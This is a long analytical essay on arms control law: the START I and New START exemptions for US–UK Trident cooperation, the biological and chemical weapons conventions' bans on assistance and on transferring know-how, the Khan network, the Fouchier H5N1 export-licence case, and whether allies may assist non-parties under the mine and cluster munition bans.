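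The ban covers only the missiles, launchers and bombers that the treaty limits. It does not mention components, blueprints or assistance, all of which the Soviet Union had tried to include in 1975. Article III extends the ban slightly by counting the first stage as a complete missile if a party stores and moves the missile in stages. A party therefore could not have sold the first stage as a part, but it could apparently have sold the upper stages. The US commentary on Article V cites the general principle that whatever a treaty does not specifically prohibit is allowed. Under SALT II, the Soviet Union could at least have called a sale of upper stages circumvention.

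### The assurances about Trident

The Soviet Union accepted the exemption only after a long exchange about what it covered. During the talks, the American negotiator Richard Burt acknowledged that the United States had to make the next move on non-circumvention, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in Moscow to the Department of State*.

In a formal statement on 9 December 1989, the United States had said that Britain had a sovereign right to an independent nuclear force and that the United States was committed to helping maintain and modernise it. That help included selling Britain the Trident II submarine missile, letting it use American test facilities, and storing its spare missiles at King's Bay in Georgia. START I set no overall limit on spare submarine missiles, so storing British spares at King's Bay did not help the United States get around a limit.

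Testing was a more serious problem. START I assigned each type of missile a number of warheads (eight for Trident II) and barred the parties from testing a missile with more re-entry vehicles than that. American negotiators said that Britain could test and deploy its Tridents with any warhead configuration, and that this would not change the number assigned to American Tridents. The United States could therefore have cheated by launching a Trident from Florida with twelve re-entry vehicles and describing it as a British test.

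On 11 July 1990 the chief US negotiator closed this route by stating that any intercontinental or submarine-launched missile fired from a test range, or from anywhere else on US soil, would count as an American missile and have to comply with all the treaty's rules, including the limits on re-entry vehicles. Launches of British missiles from British submarines would remain a British matter, and the treaty would not restrict American help with tracking them by radar. The chief Soviet negotiator replied that these assurances satisfied the Soviet Union.

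The rule was easy to apply because it depended on where the missile was launched, which the Soviet Union could observe, and not on who owned it. It would not have stopped a British submarine from testing a Trident with twelve re-entry vehicles off the American coast, and American engineers could have learned from the results. But this would have required Britain's cooperation, and the United States still could not have deployed its own Tridents with that many re-entry vehicles.

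The two sides disagreed to the end about how far the exemption extended. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty* records that Soviet negotiators tried to limit it first to Trident II and then to submarine missiles in general. The United States refused both times, arguing that the exemption covered its support for the British force as a whole.

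The statements that the two delegations exchanged on 29 July 1991 preserve this disagreement, even though the delegations had negotiated the wording together (Federation of American Scientists, *Joint Statements*, 1991). The American statement says that the pattern of cooperation "currently includes" the sale of Trident II, so the pattern could include other cooperation too. The Soviet statement says that it "currently consists of" supplying Trident II, which means that the pattern included nothing else at the time.

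The United States did make two concessions. It confirmed that it had no such arrangement with any country except Britain, and it endorsed a promise by the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, that Britain's force would remain a "minimum one", not comparable to those of the superpowers. The Soviet Union warned that it would consider itself entitled to withdraw if the United States changed its cooperation with Britain so as to circumvent the treaty's terms and purposes and alter the strategic balance.

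### Weapons based on foreign soil

START I dealt with the territory route separately, in Article V, which forbade a party to base strategic arms outside its national territory. Under the Eighth Agreed Statement, missiles, submarines and bombers had to have their permanent bases within that territory, at sites that the treaty listed. The United States' national territory included Guam and Puerto Rico. Submarines could still pass through foreign waters and visit foreign ports.

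Bombers were the difficult case, because the United States wanted to be able to use them in conventional wars far from home. The statement therefore allows a party to station them abroad temporarily for purposes "not inconsistent with the Treaty", and sets two thresholds for telling the other side:

| Bombers abroad | Time abroad | Notice required |
|---|---|---|
| 30 or fewer | 30 days or less | None |
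| 30 or fewer | More than 30 days | Before the end of the 30th day |
| More than 30 | Any length of time | Within 48 hours |

These thresholds triggered a duty to notify but did not limit the deployment. The United States could have kept 40 bombers in England for six months if it had notified Moscow and could still plausibly call the stay temporary. The American commentary counts 30 continuous days, so a party could have avoided the notice by bringing a small group home on day 29 and sending it back later. If a deployment caused concern, the parties had to discuss it and, if necessary, exchange information. They did not rule out visits to the foreign base, but neither side had a right to one.

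Even so, the Soviet Union had gained something it failed to get in 1972, when Semenov wanted the American submarine bases abroad closed. Article V barred the United States from basing missile submarines at Holy Loch in Scotland. The United States gave up little by then, because longer-range missiles had made the base less useful, and the US Navy left it in 1992, before the treaty entered into force.

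### New START and what followed it

START I expired in December 2009. The United States and Russia signed New START on 8 April 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and combined the earlier provisions on allies in Article XIII. Atomwaffen A-Z's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* reproduces the treaty.

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on transfers | First Agreed Statement, in an annex | Article XIII, in the treaty itself |
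| Prohibited recipients | "third States" | "third parties" |
| Ban on conflicting obligations | Article XVI | Article XIII |
| Exempt cooperation | Patterns existing on 31 July 1991 | Patterns existing on 8 April 2010 |
| Where the parties consult | Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission | Bilateral Consultative Commission |

"Third parties" is broader than "third States" because it could include a company or an alliance. But the exemption refers only to cooperation with "a third State", so a party could not have used it to justify a transfer to a multinational consortium.

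The new date probably mattered more. An exemption tied to 1991 would have left room for dispute over anything the United States and Britain had started since then. In 2006 they had agreed that Britain would take part in extending Trident II's service life, and later they had begun designing a common missile compartment for their next submarines. Resetting the date to 2010 brought this work within the exemption, to the extent that it needed one. Negotiators who copy an exemption from an old treaty into a new one may therefore also be exempting cooperation that began between the two treaties, a period of about two decades in this case.

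New START also kept the ban on basing strategic arms abroad and again allowed temporary bomber deployments. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the numerical limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties had already used, and it expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

Political statements about numbers took New START's place. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. When the treaty expired, President Trump called instead for a new and better one, and a few days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would observe the limits as long as the United States did. These statements do not replace Article XIII. The NPT still forbids both countries to hand over nuclear warheads, and both belong to the Missile Technology Control Regime,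 an informal group whose members agree to be very reluctant to export long-range missiles. But New START's ban on basing abroad ended with the treaty, and the NPT would not stop Russia from stationing intercontinental missiles in Belarus if Russia kept control of the warheads.

### Weighing the exemption

The best argument for the exemption is that START I would probably have had no transfer ban without it. The United States had refused such a ban in SALT II to protect its allies and would not have given up the Trident sale for START I. Once the sale was exempt, the United States could accept a ban on transfers to every other country. The Soviet Union also got more than it had under SALT II: the name of the only exempt ally, notice of transfers, and a workable rule on missile tests. Comparable disclosure in 1987 would have revealed the SS-23s in Eastern Europe before the INF Treaty was signed.

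But the exemption, though formally reciprocal, let the United States go on arming its closest ally without letting the Soviet Union start arming one of its own. The Soviet Union confirmed in a statement dated 31 July 1991 that it had no arrangements of this kind, and according to the American commentary it therefore could not create any. This mattered little at the time, because the Warsaw Pact had dissolved four weeks earlier and the Soviet Union had no obvious ally to arm. But a state that expects to acquire partners could seriously object to such an exemption in a treaty with a state that already has them.

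The treaties also left British warheads uncounted, because Britain was not a party. French warheads were uncounted for the same reason, but the exemption let the United States supply the missiles that carried the British ones. British warheads became more significant as the superpowers' limits fell. In 2021 Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads, which is about 4 per cent of START I's limit of 6,000 but 17 per cent of New START's 1,550. The comparison somewhat overstates the change, because the British figure includes warheads in storage and the New START figure does not. Russia became more concerned about British and French forces as it considered further reductions, according to the Russian International Affairs Council's *Don’t Trust and Don’t Verify. New Normality for New START*. Russian analysts are still working on ways to offset these forces, and part of a PIR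 Center report (2025) covers the subject.

The word "patterns" is also a weakness, because it has no clear limit. Suppose the United States had sold Britain 20 long-range bombers in 2000. Washington could have argued that the sale was exempt, because it had refused to confine the pattern to submarine missiles. Moscow could have replied that the pattern had never included bombers. The parties would have had to consult, but their commission could not have imposed an answer, and Moscow's 1991 statement had reserved only the right to leave the treaty. A list of exempt weapons, with a maximum number of each, would have settled in advance whether the sale was allowed, but the United States had rejected even the much looser limit to submarine missiles.

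## Designs, data and know-how under the biological and chemical weapons conventions

START I's transfer ban covered missiles, launchers and bombers, so either party could have given away drawings of them without breaching it. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 are broader. Each bans both transfer and assistance, as the NPT does, and binds all its parties equally. But these provisions don't mention designs, data or know-how, and governments have mostly dealt with them through national export law.

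### The wording of the two conventions

Article III of the BWC, reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross, forbids the transfer of biological weapons "to any recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly". Like Article I of the NPT, it also bans help or encouragement "in any way" with making or acquiring them. The assistance ban lists states, groups of states and international organisations, but it does not mention private groups, which the transfer ban covers. Read literally, Article III forbids a government to give a terrorist group a biological weapon but not to train the group's members to make one.

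The CWC does not have this gap. In the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty*, Article I(1)(a) bans the transfer of chemical weapons "to anyone", and Article I(1)(d) bans helping "anyone to engage in any activity prohibited to a State Party". The CWC's assistance ban also covers stockpiling weapons, using them and preparing to use them, while the BWC's covers only making and acquiring them.

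### Banning agents by their purpose

Article I of the BWC applies to any biological agent or toxin "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, which include protection against disease. The treaty contains no list of banned agents. The CWC similarly treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this test the general-purpose criterion. Permitted purposes under the CWC include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

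The criterion's main advantage is that it covers agents nobody had discovered when the treaty was written. In 2006 the BWC's parties confirmed that the convention applies to agents "naturally or artificially created or altered", whatever their origin. The BWC Seventh Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011) reprints the text they agreed. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent that was not on any of the CWC's lists. Under the CWC's criterion it was still a chemical weapon, because the attackers intended to poison someone. The parties added agents of this family to the lists the following year.

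The disadvantage is that the same shipment can be lawful or unlawful depending on what the recipient intends to do with it. A supplier can't always find that out, and a state that alleges a violation has to prove it. Quantity provides some evidence, since a laboratory that tests gas masks has no use for several tonnes of nerve agent.

### The chemical convention's graded lists

The CWC supplements the criterion with three lists, called schedules, which determine what companies and governments must declare, what inspectors may check and who may supply whom. The rules become looser as a chemical's peaceful uses increase:

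| Schedule | Kind of chemical | Supply to another party | Supply to a non-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons agents and others with few peaceful uses | Only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, normally with 30 days' notice from both governments | Banned |
| 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses | Allowed for permitted purposes | Banned since April 2000 |
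| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large quantities | Allowed for permitted purposes | Allowed if the recipient's government certifies the use and the users, and promises not to pass the chemical on |

The notices go to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections. The ban on supplying Schedule 2 chemicals to non-parties began three years after the convention entered into force, which gave governments time to join and a commercial reason to do so. Only a few states, including Egypt, Israel and North Korea, have not joined.

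The schedules in the Chemical Weapons Convention give customs officers names to check, but they do not define what a chemical weapon is. An unlisted chemical is still banned if someone intends it as a weapon, so inventing a new agent does not get around the ban. The schedules cover only chemicals, however. If a party sent a non-party instructions for making a Schedule 1 chemical, the supply rules would not apply, and other governments would have to rely on the general ban on assistance.

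### Whether the bans cover knowledge

The transfer bans do not plainly cover knowledge. The BWC bans the transfer of agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery, and the CWC defines a chemical weapon as certain chemicals, munitions and equipment. Neither list includes drawings or test data. The ABM Treaty's negotiators dealt with a similar gap by adding Agreed Statement G on blueprints, but the BWC and CWC have no equivalent.

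The bans on assistance are a better basis. Their phrase "in any way" naturally covers sending production instructions to a weapons programme or training its staff. But as in the NPT, they include no test of knowledge or intent to separate such help from ordinary teaching.

The BWC's review conferences have clarified some of this. The 2006 text declares that Article III is comprehensive enough to cover any recipient "at the international, national or sub-national levels", which addressed concerns about terrorist groups. It also calls for effective national export controls, so that governments authorise transfers only for permitted purposes. Under the same passage, parties should not use Article III to restrict peaceful transfers of "scientific knowledge, technology, equipment and materials", a warning that makes little sense unless the parties thought Article III could apply to knowledge.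 Such declarations are good evidence of how the parties read the treaty, but they can't amend it, and the call for export controls does not have the force of an article.

Article X of the BWC requires parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) summarises the CWC's counterpart, Article XI, as promoting free trade in chemicals and open scientific exchange for permitted purposes. Developing countries have long cited these articles against the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting governments that agree on which chemical and biological items to control. They argue that treaty members should not face trade restrictions chosen by a group they do not belong to.

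The objection has some force, because the exporting government alone decides whether a buyer's purpose is peaceful. But the duty to share covers only peaceful uses, so a supplier must be allowed to ask about the use. A licence requirement is compatible with Article X if the government grants licences to honest buyers within a reasonable time. No institution can determine whether governments do this. *BWC Article X* (2025) points out that each party interprets for itself what the article covers and what counts as compliance. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) envisaged a mechanism for cooperation under the article.

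The BWC also has no way to check whether anyone has broken Article III. *Technology Transfers Relevant to the BTWC* (2005) calls the convention weak by modern standards because it has no system of verification or enforcement. Even the CWC's inspectors look mainly for chemicals and equipment, and have no routine way to check what a country's chemists have told foreign colleagues.

### The Khan network

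The best-known illicit trade in weapon designs involved nuclear weapons. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch company that supplied Urenco, a British, Dutch and German uranium enrichment consortium. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, where he set up the government's enrichment laboratory. From the 1980s until 2003, Khan and his associates sold centrifuge designs, parts and advice to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received a nuclear weapon design.

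Khan's network relied on private firms and middlemen in many countries. A Malaysian engineering company made thousands of centrifuge parts for Libya, for example, and a businessman in Dubai arranged the order. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a ship carrying some of these parts diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him. Pakistan's government denied that it had authorised the sales.

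The NPT applied more clearly to Libya, the customer, than to most of the suppliers. Libya broke Article II by seeking help with a nuclear weapon. Article I's ban on assistance bound neither Pakistan, which was not a party, nor Malaysia, which was not a nuclear-weapon state. The treaty's safeguards condition on exports did bind Malaysia, but it did not cover drawings or advice.

A broader ban on assistance would not have been enough either, because a private company's acts rarely count as its government's own. Malaysia's government could plausibly say it knew nothing about the order. The treaty needed to require each party to control the people and firms in its territory, but the NPT does not expressly require parties to make private proliferation a crime. Article IV of the BWC requires its parties to prohibit and prevent banned activities within their territory, and Article VII of the CWC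 requires criminal laws that also apply to a party's citizens abroad.

Where national export law did apply, prosecutors did not have to show that any state had broken a treaty. In *LJN AU8255* (2005), the Dutch court Rechtbank Alkmaar convicted a man of exporting goods without a licence. The goods could be used in making weapons of mass destruction, and he had exported them to a Pakistani institute with links to Khan's laboratories.

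### Security Council Resolution 1540

In April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, using its power to bind all UN members. This was much quicker than negotiating a treaty, and it bound Pakistan, India and Israel, which would probably not have joined one.

The resolution bars states from supporting private actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It requires every state to prohibit private actors from making, acquiring or transferring such weapons, and from helping or financing attempts to do so. States must also secure sensitive materials and control their borders, exports and brokers. These controls cover "related materials", which the resolution defines to include technology as well as objects.

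The resolution did not completely solve the problem that Khan had exposed. It defines a private actor as a person or organisation that is not acting under a state's lawful authority, so if Pakistan had secretly approved the sales, the parts on private actors would arguably not have applied to Khan. The duty to control exports would still have applied, but Pakistan's own government would have been responsible for enforcing it.

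The resolution also leaves each state to decide which laws are "appropriate" and "effective". Malaysia, for example, did not pass a comprehensive export control law until 2010. A committee of the Security Council collects national reports and arranges help for governments that ask for it, but it can't penalise a government that does too little. Some governments objected that 15 states should not be making law for all the others, but in 2006 the BWC's parties declared the resolution consistent with their convention.

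### An export licence for a flu paper

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier wanted to publish the work in the American journal *Science*, partly so that health officials could recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Security officials worried that someone might use the methods to make a weapon.

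The United States handled this through its advisory board on biosecurity, without using export controls. In December 2011 the board recommended leaving out details that would help others repeat the work. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication and considered a censored version unworkable. In March the American board reversed itself and backed Fouchier's paper by 12 votes to 6, subject to some clarifications.

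The Dutch government used Regulation 428/2009, the EU's export law for dual-use goods, software and technology, which have both civil and military uses. The regulation listed H5N1 and technology for developing or producing the listed viruses, so sending the manuscript to the United States required a licence unless an exemption applied. The cabinet told parliament that it had to keep the knowledge from people who might use it to develop a biological weapon, according to the records of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that Fouchier faced up to six years in prison if he published without permission. He applied under protest on 24 April 2012, the day after the government held an international expert meeting on the risks and benefits. He received the licence on 27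 April, and *Science* published the paper in June.

Erasmus then went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed a licence. Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, sets out the arguments over two exemptions:

- **Basic scientific research.** The regulation exempted work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Fouchier said that he was studying how airborne transmission works. The government replied that the overall aim might be fundamental, but the individual experiments had practical goals.
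- **Information in the public domain.** Fouchier argued that he had used published methods. The government answered that the results were new, as their acceptance by the journal confirmed.

In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government on both points. It held that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal" and that the exemptions had to be read narrowly because the regulation was meant to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It cited Resolution 1540 in support. The court also held that scientists had no right to decide for themselves whether their work was basic research, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013). The judges accepted that licensing could delay publication but gave more weight to security.

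The court's reasoning on basic research is not very convincing. Almost every experiment tries to make something happen, so if that counts as a practical goal, little laboratory work is basic. The definition refers to what the work is "primarily" directed towards, which suggests looking at the project as a whole. But Fouchier's reading also had a serious problem, because it would have exempted very dangerous results whenever the scientist's motive was curiosity.

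In July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the judgment without deciding who was right. Fouchier had received his licence without conditions, so he had nothing to gain from a ruling, and the appeal court held that the district court should not have heard the case. The government considered its approach vindicated. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher interviewed by Arms Control Law, thought that scientists still had to apply for licences, and that anyone wanting to test the rule would have to sue before applying.

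The case also exposed practical problems. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 papers a year on listed pathogens. Van der Bruggen said that a paper in a Dutch journal would formally not be an export, although its contents might spread worldwide within minutes. The regulation also relied on a list of pathogens. Fouchier pointed out that the ruling did not apply to H7N9, a newer flu virus he also planned to study, because it was not on the list. The BWC's general-purpose criterion would cover H7N9 if someone intended it as a weapon, but a licensing office needs to know in advance which manuscripts to ask for.

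### Email, remote access and foreign colleagues

The EU replaced the 2009 law with Regulation 2021/821, which remains in force in 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), a non-binding guide for researchers, quotes the regulation's definitions. An export includes sending software or technology out of the EU by email, fax or telephone, making it available electronically to someone outside, and describing it aloud over a phone line. For most items, "technology" means only the information that gives a listed item its controlled performance. A general diagram or a sales brochure is usually not specific enough to count.

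Remote access can be an export even if nobody sends anything. According to the guide, an employee who travels abroad and opens controlled files on a server in their home country generally needs a licence first. Some EU governments consider instead whether anyone else abroad sees the files. In the United States, storing controlled data on a foreign server is not an export if the data is unclassified, stays encrypted from end to end and meets certain other conditions.

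The two systems differ most over foreigners inside the country. Under the US Commerce Department's "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Showing someone the material or explaining it aloud can count as a release. Permanent US residents and refugees are exempt. Under EU rules, an export takes place only when the technology leaves the EU.

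| Act | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Emailing a controlled drawing abroad | Export | Export |
| Showing it to a visiting Brazilian engineer | No export until the engineer takes it home | Export to Brazil at once |
| Sending an unpublished paper with controlled technology to a foreign journal | Export, unless the work is basic research or the technology is already public | Generally not controlled if the author intends to publish |

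The American rule on visitors is stricter than the EU rule, and it applies while the transfer can still be prevented. But it also counts showing a drawing to a Brazilian engineer as an export to Brazil, even if the engineer settles in Boston and never goes home. The EU rule avoids this, but it depends on someone noticing what visitors take away, and they may carry the information only in their memory.

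EU law partly makes up for this by controlling technical assistance, which includes training and advice. Authorities may require a licence for help given to a foreign resident who is temporarily in the EU if the help is, or may be, intended for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Hughes Hubbard's *The New EU Dual-Use Regulation Enters into Force* notes that this control could in theory apply even if the helper reveals no technology, whereas a US deemed export requires a release of technology. Separate US rules restrict Americans from supporting foreign weapons programmes in other ways.

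On publication, by contrast, US rules are looser than the EU's. US rules exempt research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, if the researchers have not accepted secrecy restrictions. They generally treat a manuscript as published once the author submits it for publication. In the EU, an author can't use the public-domain exemption just by publishing, because the controlled information must already have been public. The Commission's guide offers a rough test for basic research based on technology readiness levels, which measure how close a technology is to use on a scale from 1 to 9. Results from levels 1 and 2 generally qualify, levels 3 and 4 need individual assessment, and anything higher does not qualify.

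These definitions are still unsettled in practice. During 2024, EU governments exchanged views on how to apply the rules on intangible transfers and technical assistance, and on who counts as the exporter, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). In June 2026 the Commission began a general evaluation of the regulation.

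### Why intangible transfers are hard to detect

Transfers of designs and know-how are harder to detect than shipments of equipment. A customs officer can open a crate and check its contents against a list, but a drawing sent by email does not pass through customs, and encryption hides it from anyone who intercepts the message. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so an audit that would reveal a missing centrifuge will not reveal that a design or an AI model's weights have been copied. Advice that an engineer gives over dinner may leave no record.

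Much of this traffic also looks like ordinary work. Scientists send drafts to colleagues abroad every day, and authorities may be unable to pick out the few messages that could help a weapons programme unless they know what the recipient intends. They therefore depend heavily on exporters to recognise controlled information and ask for a licence. Authorities can inspect company records and server logs afterwards, but someone who breaks the law deliberately will try to avoid leaving such evidence.

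Infringement statistics can't show how many transfers evade the controls, because they leave out the ones nobody noticed. EU governments reported 270 infringements of the dual-use rules in 2024, up from 192 in 2023, against more than 133,000 authorisations and notifications. The rise could mean more evasion or better enforcement.

Intangible transfers are also hard to reverse. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme, American and British experts removed its centrifuge equipment and weapon drawings, but nobody could be sure how many copies of the drawings remained elsewhere. Swiss investigators later found electronic weapon designs on computers belonging to a family of engineers who had worked with Khan. The Swiss government ordered the files destroyed, but it could not know who else had received them.

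## Helping allies who use banned mines, cluster munitions or nuclear weapons

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forced governments to choose between their treaty and their allies. It bans antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. The United States never joined, but by 2012 every other NATO member had, so their soldiers might have to fight beside Americans who were free to lay mines. The biological and chemical weapons conventions seldom forced such a choice, because hardly any ally openly used those weapons.

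Under Article 1(1)(c), each party promises never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits. The three verbs come from the NPT, but here they apply to every party equally and also cover the weapon's use. An ally that helps an American unit lay mines breaches the treaty, even though the unit itself does not.

### What soldiers may do beside an ally that lays mines

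The treaty does not define "assist", so governments defined it for themselves in declarations, laws and military orders. Human Rights Watch's *The Prohibition on Assistance in the Mine Ban Treaty (Article 1)* (2009) collects their positions. Many parties agreed that "mere participation" in a joint operation with a non-party is lawful, and 43 declared that they would not take part in planning or carrying out the use of mines. They disagreed about almost everything in between:

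| Act | Stricter answer | Looser answer |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a joint operation | Canada: its officers may serve on a multinational staff but may not plan the use of mines | Czech Republic: "mere participation" in planning should not expose soldiers to prosecution, even if allies use mines |
| Guarding soldiers who lay mines | New Zealand: this is active assistance and banned | Australia: this is permissible indirect support |
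| Sheltering behind an ally's minefield | Brazil: the whole operation is unlawful if the mines directly benefit the party | Norway: soldiers may use the cover but may not strengthen or renew the minefield |
| Letting an ally's mines cross the country | Sweden: banned by land, sea and air | Germany: would not rule out protecting allied transports |
| Storing an ally's mines | Cyprus: the assistance ban covers storage | Germany, Japan, Qatar and the United Kingdom: American stocks are outside their jurisdiction or control |

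Australia's answers follow from the declaration it made when it ratified the treaty. That declaration limits assistance to "actual and direct physical participation" in a banned activity. Canada's answers come from orders its chief of defence staff issued in 1998. Canadian forces may not request mines, even indirectly, or agree to rules of engagement that let a combined force use them. An ally in the same operation may still plan to lay mines with its own troops for its own national purposes.

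The survey records no government's position on refuelling an aircraft that carries mines. Under Australia's definition, a tanker crew would probably not be assisting, because another crew drops the mines. New Zealand counts covering fire for mine-layers as active assistance, so it would be odd for it to exempt refuelling a mine-laying aircraft.

Whether a party may allow transit or storage depends partly on the treaty's definitions. A "transfer" requires a change of ownership and control as well as movement across a border, so a country that only lets American mines pass through has not transferred them, and anyone who objects has to rely on the assistance ban. The duty to destroy stockpiles covers mines under a party's "jurisdiction or control", so Germany, Japan, Qatar and the United Kingdom denied having either over the American mines. The British position was awkward because Britain also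 told other parties that it prohibited foreign mines on its territory. It explained that the American mines at Diego Garcia, a British island in the Indian Ocean with a US base, were aboard American ships. Italy, Norway and Spain avoided the problem because the United States removed its mines from all three.

The parties never agreed on a common definition of "assist". Human Rights Watch (2001) had asked them to settle what it meant for joint operations, storage and transit, but their first review conference, in 2004, did not do so (Human Rights Watch 2007). Earlier in 2004, Germany had objected to a draft list of forbidden acts, seeing no merit in defining "behavior which it knows it cannot live up to" under its agreements with allied forces on its soil. Japan argued that in treaties of this kind "a certain degree of abstraction is indispensable" because it lets states in different situations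 join.

Japan's argument had some merit, since a precise ban might have kept some American allies out of the treaty. The vagueness also did little visible harm, because the United States hardly used antipersonnel mines after the Gulf War of 1991 and no ally had to defend its definition in a real case.

### How the cluster munitions convention got an interoperability clause

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells and rockets that scatter dozens or hundreds of small explosives over a wide area. Many of these explosives fail to go off at first and go on killing people for years, much as mines do. American and British forces used nearly 13,000 cluster munitions in three weeks of fighting in Iraq in 2003. When governments began negotiating a ban in 2007, joint operations with allies who used these weapons were a practical worry.

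In February 2008 twelve governments, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, circulated a paper on the problem. The United States did not join the talks but lobbied friendly governments. WikiLeaks later published more than 400 American diplomatic cables on cluster munitions. According to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025), the cables record many attempts to influence the treaty text, particularly on joint operations and American stockpiles.

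The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which negotiators adopted in Dublin in May 2008, has two relevant articles. Article 1(1)(c) repeats the Mine Ban Treaty's assistance ban without the words "in any way". Article 21, which the negotiators added at the end, is an interoperability clause, meaning a provision that lets a party take part in military operations with non-parties that use a weapon it has renounced. It has four paragraphs:

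1. Each party must encourage non-parties to join.
2. Each party must tell the non-parties it works with about its obligations, and make its best efforts to discourage them from using cluster munitions.
3. "Notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1", parties and their soldiers "may engage in military cooperation and operations" with non-parties that "might engage in activities prohibited to a State Party".
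4. Paragraph 3 does not authorise a party to develop, produce or acquire cluster munitions, to "itself" stockpile, transfer or use them, or to "expressly request" their use where it has exclusive control over the choice of munitions.

A Canadian officer later told a parliamentary committee that Article 21 was a necessary transition provision that let states such as Canada join while some of their allies stayed out (openparliament.ca).

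### Two readings of Article 21(3)

On the narrow reading, paragraph 3 permits a party to take part in joint operations, but the assistance ban still applies in full during them. The Cluster Munition Coalition counts at least 38 parties and signatories that hold this view, including Belgium, Germany, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden. On the broad reading, paragraph 3 also permits acts that would otherwise count as assistance. Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom have supported this reading. France, the Netherlands and Spain say that the article permits joint operations but have not specified what help it allows.

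The difference matters most in ordinary staff work. Suppose a British officer at an American-led headquarters arranges the refuelling of aircraft that may carry cluster bombs. The officer is protected under the broad reading, but under the narrow one, the officer may serve at the headquarters and yet arranging the refuelling could be a breach. The Coalition's list of forbidden help includes transporting an ally's cluster munitions, agreeing to rules of engagement that allow their use, helping to plan their use and training others to use them.

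*Staying True to the Ban on Cluster Munitions* (Agule, Cohen and colleagues, 2009) makes the best case for the narrow reading. It argues that the treaty's purpose was to end the harm from cluster munitions "for all time", and that an exception for help would let parties do everything short of firing them. Bonnie Docherty, who supervised the paper, said in a press release carried by Common Dreams (2009) that the broad reading would let signatories "load and prime the gun" so long as someone else pulled the trigger. Human Rights Watch (2011) added that the broad reading makes Article 21 contradict itself, because one paragraph would require parties to discourage the use of cluster munitions while the next let them help with it.

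That last argument is weaker than it seems. A government can urge an ally not to use cluster munitions and, if the ally ignores the advice, keep refuelling its aircraft, though this may be hypocritical.

Paragraph 4 is harder to reconcile with the narrow reading, because it lists what paragraph 3 does not authorise and leaves out assistance. Agule and colleagues reply that the list is illustrative. They can fairly point out that a list of forbidden acts does not make everything else lawful, and that most of the items only repeat Article 1.

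The item on requests is harder to explain away. If a British commander asks for a cluster strike but an American general makes the final choice of weapon, the request is surely an attempt to "encourage or induce" the use of cluster munitions under Article 1(1)(c). If Article 1(1)(c) applied in full to joint operations, it would forbid every such request, and the drafters would have had no reason to mention only requests where the party has exclusive control over the choice of weapon. The words "notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1" also suggest that the exception permits some acts that Article 1 would otherwise forbid. Under the Mine Ban Treaty, many parties already accepted that mere participation was lawful without any exception, so an exception covering only participation would have been unnecessary, though nervous governments may have wanted it for certainty.

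But paragraph 3 probably does not exempt help with a known cluster munition attack, a limit that supporters of the broad reading tend to overlook. The paragraph covers cooperation with states that "might" use cluster munitions. This wording supports an exception for general military help, such as fuel, intelligence or a call for air support, to an ally whose choice of weapons is still open. It fits much less well if a party's officers help prepare a particular strike and know that the ally will use cluster munitions in it.

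### British, Australian and other laws

The United Kingdom put the broad reading into its Cluster Munitions (Prohibitions) Act 2010, which makes breaking the convention's bans a crime but gives people a defence for conduct in military cooperation with non-parties. In June 2025 Lord Godson asked in the House of Lords whether British troops could still face a legal challenge, given what Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School had written. The minister replied that he was satisfied they could not, and that British forces had worked with non-parties since 2010, "including in combat". Another member read out paragraph 3 and asked whether it answered the question (Hansard's *Cluster Munitions Convention* (2025)), but it does so only partly, because the dispute is about what that paragraph permits.

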